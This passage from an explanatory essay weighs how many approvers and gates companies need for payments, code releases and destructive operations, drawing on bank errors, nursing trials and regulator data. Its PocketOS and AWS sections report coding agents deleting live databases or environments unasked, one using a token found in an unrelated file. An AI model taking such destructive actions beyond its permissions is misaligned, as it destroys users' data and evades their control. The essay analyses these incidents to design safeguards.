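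*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. It compares a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a polyarchy, where any one of several decision makers can accept it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. Which is better depends on how common bad projects are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees and counts the time members spend deciding as a cost.

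The table applies these arrangements to an approval gate, assuming independent misses and a 2% rate of false rejections per approver.

| Arrangement | Wrong actions stopped if d = 50% | Wrong actions stopped if d = 13.6% | Correct actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 50% | 13.6% | 2% |
| Two, and both must approve | 75% | 25.4% | 4.0% |
| Three, and all must approve | 87.5% | 35.5% | 5.9% |
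| Three, and any two must approve | 50% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Two, and either may approve | 25% | 1.8% | 0.04% |

A majority vote improves on a single approver only if each person catches more than half of the wrong actions. If they catch fewer than half, the vote is worse than a single approver, because the one person who notices a problem is usually outvoted. The last row describes a company where someone who is refused can take the same request to another approver. Many companies probably allow this without meaning to, and it makes the gate weaker than a single approver.

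The cost rule for gates also applies to each extra approver. The nth approver can catch only what the others missed, so they prevent an expected loss of p × d × (1 − d)^(n − 1) × L. In the invented example of a change to a supplier's bank details, 1% of changes are wrong (p), a wrong one loses $250,000 (L) and each approver catches half of the wrong changes they see (d). The first approver prevents $1,250 of expected loss per change, the second $625 and the third about $313. If each approval costs $20, the company should use six approvers, because the sixth prevents $39 and a seventh would prevent slightly less than $20.

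False rejections can greatly reduce the number of approvers worth having. In the mass-mailing example, one approver prevents $1,000 of expected loss. Suppose that each correct mailing earns $30,000 and each approver wrongly stops 2% of them. The first approver then costs $614 in time, delay and lost mailings, which is less than the loss prevented. A second would cost $602 but prevent only another $500.

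### Shared blind spots

Assuming that approvers make mistakes independently leads to the absurd answer of six approvers for one change of bank details. But people in the same team have usually had the same training, and they look at the same screen.

Suppose nobody in the team would recognise 40% of the wrong actions, and each approver independently catches five-sixths of the rest. One approver still catches half of all wrong actions, but two catch 58.3%, three catch 59.7%, and no number of approvers can catch more than 60%. On the bank details, the second approver prevents $208 of expected loss instead of $625, the third prevents $35, and a fourth would cost more than they saved. If one approver already catches everything the team can recognise, a second adds nothing.

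To find out whether two approvers tend to miss the same errors, a company has to give them the same planted errors and count how many they both miss. If each catches half and they are independent, they should both miss about 25 in 100. If they both miss 42, they tend to miss the same errors. Measuring each approver separately wouldn't show this, because each one's catch rate is 50% in both cases.

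Pairing a person with software does not guarantee independent errors either. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 16 expected if their errors were independent of auto mode's.

### Citibank's Revlon payment

In August 2020, three people at Citibank handled a payment under a procedure meant to catch mistakes, and all three made the same mistake. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, describes the events in detail in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022).

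Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August, it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. A few lenders were also exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, so Citibank had to rebuild its record of who was owed what. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, its loan software, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank.

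Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. A "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" verified it and an "approver" gave final permission. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

Flexcube sent payments out of the bank unless someone suppressed them. To suppress a payment, the manual told staff to enter the wash account in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal". All three people believed the "principal" field alone was enough, according to the trial court, as quoted in Fox's commentary for compliance staff, *Too Complex to Succeed*.

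Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a confirmation prompt with a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. The interest did have to go to the lenders, so the warning seemed to describe the correct payment, and the checker clicked yes. Citibank sent the lenders the interest and about $894 million of its own money, and discovered the mistake the next day.

Every reviewer had the same wrong idea of what a correct entry looked like, so d was zero for this error, and any number of similarly trained colleagues would have approved it too. Someone who knew nothing about the three fields could have caught it by asking how much money was about to leave Citibank. Revlon had sent only enough to cover the interest, so an automatic check comparing outgoing money with incoming money would have flagged the payment as more than 100 times too large.

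Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer*. In February 2021, a trial judge let them keep it under a New York rule that can protect creditors who had no notice that a debt payment was a mistake. In September 2022, the Second Circuit set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that the rule did not apply, because the loan was not due for another three years and the asset managers had notice of the mistake. Parts of the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of face value at the time, so it would have been strange for Revlon to repay it early and in full.

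Citibank won its appeal, but only after two years of expensive litigation. The ruling also depended on facts that a bank can't count on. If the loan had been due that week, the lenders would have had a much stronger claim to the money.

### The $81 trillion entry

Double-checking also failed at Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, in April 2024. An employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next business day, also missed the error (Estrada, 2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, summarising the *Financial Times* report).

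A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the error 90 minutes after the entry was posted. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later. *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that no money left the bank. The bank told both journalists that a payment of that size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped it.

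The employee who found the error was doing review afterwards, not approving payments at the gate, so the case doesn't show that the gate needed three approvers. That person was looking at account balances, which an $81 trillion entry distorts however ordinary the form looked. The review worked because the mistake was between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, where the bank could reverse it. An upper limit on the amount field would have taken even less effort.

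Lake adds that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes a wrong amount but can recover the money. These figures and the two stories cover errors that got past the checks. Nobody reports the wrong payments that a checker sends back, so the Citi cases show how double-checking can fail but provide almost no evidence of how often it does.

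### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer better evidence on how often a second check helps, because many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before giving it to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The review concluded that there was insufficient evidence to tell whether double-checking works.

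The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, defended double checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but argued for using double checks selectively, with the nurses working independently.

One of the better experiments is Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), which assigned 43 pairs of nurses to check medicines singly or together in a simulated emergency. Every double-checking pair noticed a wrong vial, an error visible on the label, compared with 54% of the single-checking group. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, which they had to calculate, compared with 9% of the single-checking group. The groups were small enough for chance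 to explain the difference in dose errors noticed.

A larger trial from March 2026 tested independent double-checking directly. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with a single check and others with an independent double check, in random order. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to find an error that the researchers had planted. The table compares what the nurses caught with what the formula for independent approvers predicts from their single-check rates.

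| Nurses | One nurse | Two nurses, predicted | Two nurses, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half the predicted gain. Experienced nurses came close to the full predicted gain. Newer nurses did no better with a double check (67%) than alone (73%), and the difference is small enough to be chance.

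The trial points to social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task. Newer nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that some relied on the second checker. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats d as fixed. For example, an approver working alone might catch half of all errors. If two such approvers rely on each other and each catches less than 29%, together they catch fewer errors than one would alone.

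The double check also took about five more minutes per set of medicines. According to the trial report, double checking may be unsuitable as a universal policy, and hospitals might gain more by improving single checks. That advice probably applies to approval gates too, but the nurses had unusually good reason to stay alert. The simulation contained roughly one error for every two doses, far more than an approver of payments or releases would see.

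In ordinary hospital work, many double checks are not independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten them. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, the lack of a free colleague and a sense that the check is unnecessary. When a check does take place, the first nurse may announce the drug and dose, and the colleague then looks for confirmation. A junior nurse may also hesitate to question a senior one. Hospitals often measure compliance by whether two people signed, which doesn't show whether the second person checked anything.

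### Two officials and a bribe

Companies also rely on segregation of duties to stop dishonesty, and anti-corruption guidance applies the same idea to officials under the name "four-eyes principle". But a dishonest person may find it easy to recruit a colleague.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle with a bribery game. A player acting as a firm offers an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter triples. The official can reject the bribe, which mostly benefits the public, or accept it. An official who accepts then chooses whether to return the favour. Doing so costs the official 4 units, earns the firm 16 and costs the public 24. The public's losses reduced either the earnings of other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Each group played ten rounds.

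In some groups one official decided, and in others two officials decided together. The pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange messages. If they then failed to agree, the honest option took effect automatically, so either official could veto corruption. If each official independently accepted a corrupt deal half of the time, both would accept it only a quarter of the time.

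Corrupt deals became more frequent with two officials. Schikora ran one version in which each of the two officials received the full tripled amount, to separate the effect of deciding together from that of sharing a bribe. He concluded from the messages that arguments about profit dominated the discussions and displaced concern for the public. Pairs were also better at working out that returning favours would keep the bribes coming.

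The veto failed because the officials could see each other's choices and talk before using it. The game also lacked much of what protects a company. Neither official could report the other, nobody investigated, and the bribe reached both officials without anyone having to risk approaching them.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, had pairs decide whether to offer a bribe rather than accept one. Having two people decide made no difference when the game was played once but reduced bribes when it was repeated. Lambsdorff's critique of standard anti-corruption practice, *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, includes the four-eyes principle among its six examples. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, notes several cases outside the laboratory in which someone bribed a whole group of decision makers.

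This is a reason to choose approvers who don't work side by side every day and to change the pairings from time to time. It doesn't justify letting one person both create a payee and pay it.

### Making a second approver independent

A company can make a second approver more useful by giving that person different information from the first. If both approvers of a payment read only the invoice, a forged one may fool them both, even if they read it carefully. The second approver could instead look at the purchase order, the supplier's payment history or the balance the payment would leave. Phoning the supplier on a known number to confirm new bank details is a stronger check, because it doesn't rely on documents the forger controls.

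The second approver should also answer a different question. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* summarises a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. At Citibank, everyone gave the same wrong answer to "Is this entry correct?", but to answer "How much will leave the bank?" they would have needed only a number on the screen. For a code release, one reviewer could answer whether the change does what the developer intended, and another how the team would withdraw it.

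A different tool can reveal problems that a second approver can't see by looking at the same screen. For a payment, the tool might be a bank report instead of the accounting software. For a database change, it might be a trial run on a copy, which shows how many records the command would delete. The tool can replace the second approver if the question has a definite answer, such as whether a total exceeds the money received.

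Neither approver should see the other's decision before making their own. An assistant who sees the finance director's approval on a request has to contradict the director to refuse it. Software can send the request to both people at once and reveal their answers only when both have replied. This also reduces the delay. If each takes 20 minutes to respond, the action waits 20 minutes instead of 40. A few reviews will be unnecessary because the other approver would have refused anyway, but wrong actions are usually rare enough that this wastes little time.

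Hiding approvers' decisions from each other does not prevent social loafing, because each approver still knows that a colleague is checking. Planting errors and measuring each approver's catch rate separately might help, since no one could then rely on a colleague's result, but none of these studies tried it.

One approver is therefore the right number for most gates, and before paying for a second, a company should ask whether an automatic check would catch more. A second approver makes sense where a single wrong action could cause a large, permanent loss, or where the first approver might be stealing. Even then, the company should be able to name an error that the second approver would catch and the first would miss. A third approver should likewise catch an error that the first two would miss, but few would, because by then the company has usually run out of people who would look at anything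 new.

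## Code deployment: does approval before release prevent failures?

Most code releases are easy to undo. Engineers or software can restore the old version within minutes, monitoring usually detects a crash about as quickly, and a staged release limits how many customers see a fault. Companies release code often, so a gate on every release takes reviewers many hours. A delay does little harm when the change is a new colour scheme, but much more when it repairs a broken page. Most faults are honest mistakes, though attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a project. When a release fails, the company loses sales and its customers lose the service for a while.

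Some other operations on live systems are much harder to reverse.

| Operation | What the company can undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new version | The code | Lost orders, and wrong records that the new version wrote |
| Deleting data | The deletion, if a separate backup exists | The loss of everything newer than the backup |
| Widening someone's access | The permission | Anything that person read or changed in the meantime |
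| Exposing a password or key | Its validity, by replacing it | Anything a stranger did with it first |

A gate before release covers these operations only if they are part of a release. An engineer or agent with the right password can also carry them out directly.

### A million changes at financial firms

In *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), studied over a million changes that 23 wholesale, retail and insurance firms made to their live systems in 2019, before AI agents wrote much code. The average firm made 35,000 changes, or about 135 every working day. Failed changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of those that firms rated as high severity.

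| Kind of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Firms usually require a change advisory board to approve major changes, meaning those they consider high-risk or high-impact. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards provide much assurance and suggested that many work more like flight control, presumably by scheduling changes so that they don't collide.

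Firms send their riskiest changes to boards, so those changes would probably fail more often under any system. Their higher failure rate therefore doesn't show that boards cause failures. The FCA found that 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, but that figure doesn't show how many incidents the boards prevented. They would have prevented half if the rate without boards had been 7.6%, and none if it had been 3.8% anyway.

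The high approval rate also doesn't show whether the boards prevented failures. If they reviewed every major change and approved exactly 90%, they rejected about 7,600. Those changes may all have been sound, in which case the boards only caused delay, but if all of them would have failed, the boards stopped about three-quarters of the faulty changes. The boards that rejected nothing stopped no faults by refusal, although engineers may have prepared more carefully because they faced a review.

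A better test would compare changes just above a firm's cutoff for "major" with changes just below it, because the two groups would be about equally risky but only the first would go to the board. The FCA didn't publish such a comparison. In its data, major changes caused about 2,600 of more than 13,700 incidents, so even boards that caught every faulty change they reviewed would have prevented less than a fifth of these incidents.

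Emergency changes skip or speed up some of the usual checks, yet they caused incidents slightly less often than average. The FCA suggests that engineers may take more care in an emergency, or may not log a new incident because one is already open. If some incidents weren't logged, the 1.5% incident rate for emergency changes is too low.

Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had better results, but they also differed in other ways. Among firms that released at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated the process, and they tended to have less old technology. So a bank that started releasing changes to a 30-year-old system every week might not get the same results.

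Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year also had fewer incidents. Stable rules may help because people learn how to use them. Firms may also rewrite their rules after bad outages, in which case new rules would be a result of failures rather than a cause. Firms that made more use of DevOps methods, which bring developers and operations staff together, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA drew no firm conclusion from this because the sample was small, but it is a reason not to treat the study as clear support for fast release.

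### How delay makes releases larger

DORA's 2019 survey found that teams that needed approval from outside the team, whether from a board or a senior manager, delivered software more slowly. It found no evidence that teams with more formal outside approval had fewer failed changes.

DORA's explanation is that changes accumulate while they wait for approval, which makes the eventual release larger. A larger release affects more of the live system at once and is more likely to fail. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation. It also warns of a vicious circle in which a company responds to an outage by adding approvals, which make the next release even larger.

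In the earlier example, a weekly board's 40 changes go live together. If each change has the FCA's average 1.6% chance of causing an incident, and the faults are independent, the combined release has a 48% chance of containing at least one bad change. Releasing the changes separately wouldn't reduce the average number of bad ones, which is 0.64. Batching adds faults only if something else goes wrong. For example, developers might rush unfinished work to meet the board's deadline and avoid waiting another week.

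The survey has the same problem of cause and effect as the FCA's data, since a company may set up a board because its releases keep failing. Finding no evidence of a benefit is also weaker than showing there is none. The link between small releases and success is more convincing, because DORA found it in survey answers and the FCA in firms' own records.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change when the developer adds it to the shared code, with automated tests to catch faults early. Approval boards would coordinate teams, improve the process and decide business questions, such as whether to accept more risk to release a product sooner, instead of examining individual changes. DORA (2019) also reported that the best teams were both fast and stable.

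### Reviewing code that agents write

AI tools have made it harder to be both fast and stable. DORA's 2025 survey no longer linked AI coding tools to slower delivery but still linked them to instability (TechTarget, 2025). *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises the result as more throughput, often with less stability when a team's foundations are weak. Google Cloud (2025), the company behind DORA, lists strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback among those foundations. In the same survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote.

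In a 2026 guide to estimating the return on AI tools, DORA warns that more code moving faster can overwhelm manual review gates, according to InfoQ (2026). In its sample calculation, DORA assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which adds $344,000 in downtime costs. The 6% is an assumption, not a measured effect of AI.

Companies that sell tools to software teams have more recent data, though they have a commercial interest in the problems they find. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI had written more than half of merged code by the second quarter of 2026. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found that the volume of code had risen and its quality had fallen at every later stage. Faros disputes DORA's conclusion that good engineering foundations protect a team.

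Later figures show improvement in testing but little in review. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on 22 million automated workflows that the testing company CircleCI recorded in August. Tests on the main version of the code were passing more often, after a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. But most teams weren't delivering any faster, because reviewing and combining changes hadn't become much easier. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October report by the toolmaker JetBrains of similar pressure on reviewers.

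A developer who spends two hours a day on review, at 15 minutes per change, can review eight changes. If agents raise the number to 18 changes a day, the developer must either spend less than seven minutes on each or let the queue grow by 50 changes every working week. If the queue grows, peer review causes the same delay that DORA blamed on boards, and developers are again tempted to put more into each change.

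A team can limit how many unfinished changes each developer may have and reject changes that are too large to review properly. It can also rely less on review. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI helped Spotify more than double the number of changes it merged each month. The company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases, among other things.

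All these figures measure the amount of code that reviewers face, not how many faults they catch. A company could measure the latter by deliberately adding faults to the code its reviewers check and counting how many they find.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the date, which matches founder Crane's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

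The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential problem. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file.

PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. As a result, a single request took nine seconds to delete the volume that held both the live data and Railway's backups.

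On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, and that Crane announced this on 27 April. Railway keeps separate disaster backups away from its main site. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, explains that the request had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

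A gate at merge or release would not have caught this, because the agent sent a request straight to Railway without proposing a code change or starting a release. A permission prompt in Cursor might have stopped it, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but an approver who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have made the same guess.

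Railway was in a better position to ask the question, because it could have shown the name of the live service that used the volume. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name is too weak, since an agent that can send a deletion request can send a name with it. Email is also too weak if the agent can read the mailbox, so a prompt on the owner's phone would be safer.

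Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay on dashboard deletions to deletions made by direct request. People had needed that protection before any agent did. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked Railway for help after deleting the wrong one of two volumes by direct request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

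Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, soon enough for a 48-hour delay before deletion to save the data. But the service may still be down until the owner restores the volume. If an attacker deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends on Sunday, before staff at many small companies return to work. Requiring approval can prevent the deletion altogether if the approver refuses it.

A token limited to staging would have made both protections unnecessary in this case, because the agent could have deleted only test data. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that this option wasn't obvious when creating a token.

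PocketOS recovered because Railway had backups that PocketOS didn't know about. Other companies may not have such backups. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions agents that dropped 87 database tables after a warning and deleted a database and its backups. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools, and blames the tools rather than the agents.

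### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

Amazon's online shop failed several times in early March 2026. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, reported that Amazon lost 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. The newspaper also reports that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, as reporting that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting.

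Amazon rejected this account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

Amazon seems to have tightened approval for its most important systems. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems, during which two people must review a change before an engineer makes it. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports the reset alongside Amazon's denial that junior engineers need senior sign-off for every AI-assisted change. The reset is compatible with that denial because it applies to all changes to critical systems, whether or not they involve AI. The Financial Times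 and Amazon still contradict each other about senior sign-off. The note may have described a plan that Amazon never put into effect, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

If such a rule existed, it would be a poor way to choose which changes need more approval. When AI writes more than half of merged code, it would cover most changes, including trivial ones, but miss a dangerous command that an engineer typed by hand. It would also give senior engineers the longest review queues.

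According to the internal documents, the outage on 5 March came from a change that someone released without the formal documentation and approval process. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from the Business Insider report, adds that in some failures a rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed. We can't tell whether a reviewer would have noticed the fault on 5 March. But requiring a second reviewer doesn't stop changes from skipping review, so the first fix should be to make the existing gate impossible to bypass.

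Amazon's own explanation also suggests a fix other than more approvers. The company says its systems let the engineer's mistake have a wider effect than they should have. A reviewer who trusted the same outdated wiki might have approved the mistake, but a limit on how far a change can spread would have reduced the harm even then.

A December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was more like the one at PocketOS. The Financial Times reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that shows customers their costs was unavailable for 13 hours. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and that peer review was not mandatory. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

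### Where to put the gates

Ordinary code should have one gate, at merge. The approver should be a colleague who neither wrote the change nor gave the task to an agent, and the repository should block any merge without that approval. Tests should run first.

A routine staged release should go ahead without another approval gate, unless a rule, such as the card industry's, requires one. Software can compare error rates and restore the old version faster than an approver can read a request.

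The system that executes a destructive or access-changing operation, such as the database host or the service that grants permissions, should require explicit approval first. The approval request should go to the data's owner through a channel the agent can't use, and it should name the live system and what that system would lose. The agent's credentials shouldn't be enough to carry out the operation.

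| Operation | Approval gate | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Routine code change | One colleague, at merge | Automated tests |
| Staged release of approved code | None | Monitoring and automatic return to the old version |
| Deleting live data or backups | The data's owner, at the system that deletes it | Delayed deletion and a separate backup |
| Widening access to a live system | The system's owner, where the permission takes effect | Access that expires |
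| Restoring old code, withdrawing access or replacing a leaked key | None | Review afterwards |
| Large migration that engineers can't divide | Technical and business experts, before it starts | A rehearsed way back |

Emergency steps that reduce harm don't require prior approval, but they can still cause damage. If a new version has changed how the database stores orders, the old code may be unable to read them after a rollback, so engineers should test the rollback before each such release.

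The FCA's 1.6% failure rate supports leaving out the release gate, but a higher rate could change the answer. At the 6% rate in DORA's sample calculation, if a failed release costs $1,000 and approval costs $20, a release gate would pay for itself if the approver caught more than a third of the faults. Catching that many would be hard, since the tests and a reviewer have already missed these faults, but it is possible. If a staged release limits the loss to $70, as in the earlier checkout example, even a perfect approver would prevent only $4.20 of loss per release. A company that can't stage its releases therefore has a much better reason to keep the gate.

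The same calculation makes peer review at merge hard to justify by ordinary faults alone. At $70 per fault, a $20 review would pay for itself only if more than 28% of changes were faulty, even with a reviewer who caught every fault. Peer review is easier to justify for problems that monitoring may never detect, such as a security hole, a wrong tax rate or code that a dishonest colleague has planted. A team with too few reviewers could let automatic checks approve changes to its internal test tools and save its reviewers for code that handles money, access or personal data.

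The gate on deletion works much better. In the earlier example of a destructive database change, it was worth having even with approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. Approvers at PocketOS would probably have been more alert, because nobody there expected to delete anything and a request to destroy the live database would have stood out. If the same people had to approve the removal of 30 test volumes a day, they might approve them out of habit, so deleting test data should not require approval.

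Approval would have been less help to the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume. The customer expected a deletion, and both volumes belonged to the same database service, so a prompt that named only the service could have looked right. The prompt would have had to show which volume held the recent data. Delayed deletion would have protected the customer even without a better prompt, which is why the table includes both.

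For AWS's cost tool, an approval gate on the system that deletes environments would have let a person see the agent's choice before it took effect. Whether a gate would have helped with the outage on 5 March depends on the kind of change that caused it. If the change was ordinary code, an enforced merge gate would at least have required someone to look at it, and a staged release would have limited the losses. If it was a setting that engineers could alter directly, neither safeguard would have applied. Companies should therefore require the same merge approval and staged release for settings as for code, where their systems allow it.

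This arrangement is weakest for the changes the FCA classes as major. Participants in the FCA's workshops said that such changes fail more often because they are complex and engineers can't break them into smaller ones. A bank that moves all its accounts to a new system in one weekend can't try the move on 5% of traffic first, and it may not be able to return to the old system once customers start making payments on the new one. Before that point, people who know both the technology and the business should still decide whether to go ahead. The FCA found fewer incidents at firms that drew on both kinds of knowledge.

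Instead of repeating the code review, the approvers should ask how the bank would return to the old system, who has rehearsed the return and at what hour it stops being possible. They should also record what they change in each plan. If a board approves every plan for a year without changing any, the bank could drop the approval step and coordinate releases with a shared calendar.

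## Payments: which transfers need approval?

A payment is much harder to reverse than a code release. The company usually needs the recipient's cooperation to get the money back, which a thief won't give. Thieves also study how companies approve invoices and design their requests to pass. Delaying a payment rarely does much harm, because most suppliers give their customers weeks to pay. A gate on payments can therefore prevent more loss than a gate on routine code, and the delay does less harm. Where to place the gate depends on how the money is sent and how thieves get into the payment process.

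### How long a company can stop a payment

| Payment type | Last chance to stop it | Recall afterwards | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Before the bank authorises it, within seconds | A dispute, often for up to about four months | The seller or the card's issuer, if the dispute succeeds |
| Batch transfer | The bank's cut-off time, often hours after release | Reversal of certain errors within days | The payer, if the recipient has emptied the account |
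| Wire | Before the bank sends it, often within minutes | A request that the recipient can usually refuse | The payer |
| Instant payment | Before release | The same kind of request | The payer, with exceptions for some consumers and very small businesses |

Card networks let the payer's bank take money back from the seller's bank if the goods never arrived or someone used a stolen card. This process, called a chargeback, doesn't help a company that agreed to a bad price.

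Batch transfers carry most payrolls and many supplier payments. The company sends its bank a file, and the bank passes the payments on at set times, so staff can cancel a payment until the cut-off. On ACH, the main US batch network, a company has five banking days after settlement to reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a payment to the wrong recipient. The reversal can fail if the recipient's account is empty.

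Wires and instant payments leave almost no time to recall them. According to EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026), nobody can recall an instant payment on Monday if it arrived on Sunday, so any control that relied on slow settlement stops working. Britain has restored some of the delay. Payment firms there may hold certain payments for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer, according to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026).

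Approval covers only the payments that a company starts, so it doesn't cover ACH debits, which the payee collects without anyone at the company releasing the money. Approval also doesn't prevent a thief from stealing a check after a manager has signed it and changing the payee. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body, surveyed 465 corporate finance staff in January 2026. It found that 58% of organisations had experienced attempted or actual check fraud in 2025, 30% debit fraud and 25% wire fraud (AFP, 2026). For checks and debits, a company needs its bank to automatically compare each item with a list of those the company expects.

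Who pays for a fraud depends mainly on whether the law counts the payment as authorised. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, the payment is unauthorised. In October, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) that a bank must refund such a payment at once, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can try to recover the money from the customer later. In the United States, a business may bear such a loss if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on.

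If a thief deceives an employee into making a payment, it usually counts as authorised and the company bears the loss. Britain makes the sending and receiving payment firms split the cost of refunding many such victims, up to £85,000 (Freshfields, 2026), but the scheme covers only consumers, very small businesses and charities. Ireland lacks broad protection, and customers there bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in fraud losses that payment providers recorded in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

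### How thieves use changed bank details

Honest mistakes are often easy to catch and repair. Software can spot an invoice number that the company has already paid, and a supplier who is paid twice will usually return the money or deduct it from the next bill. Forgery is harder to catch because the forger avoids whatever the company checks. A forger can take a real invoice and change only the account number, so the amount is still right and the goods did arrive.

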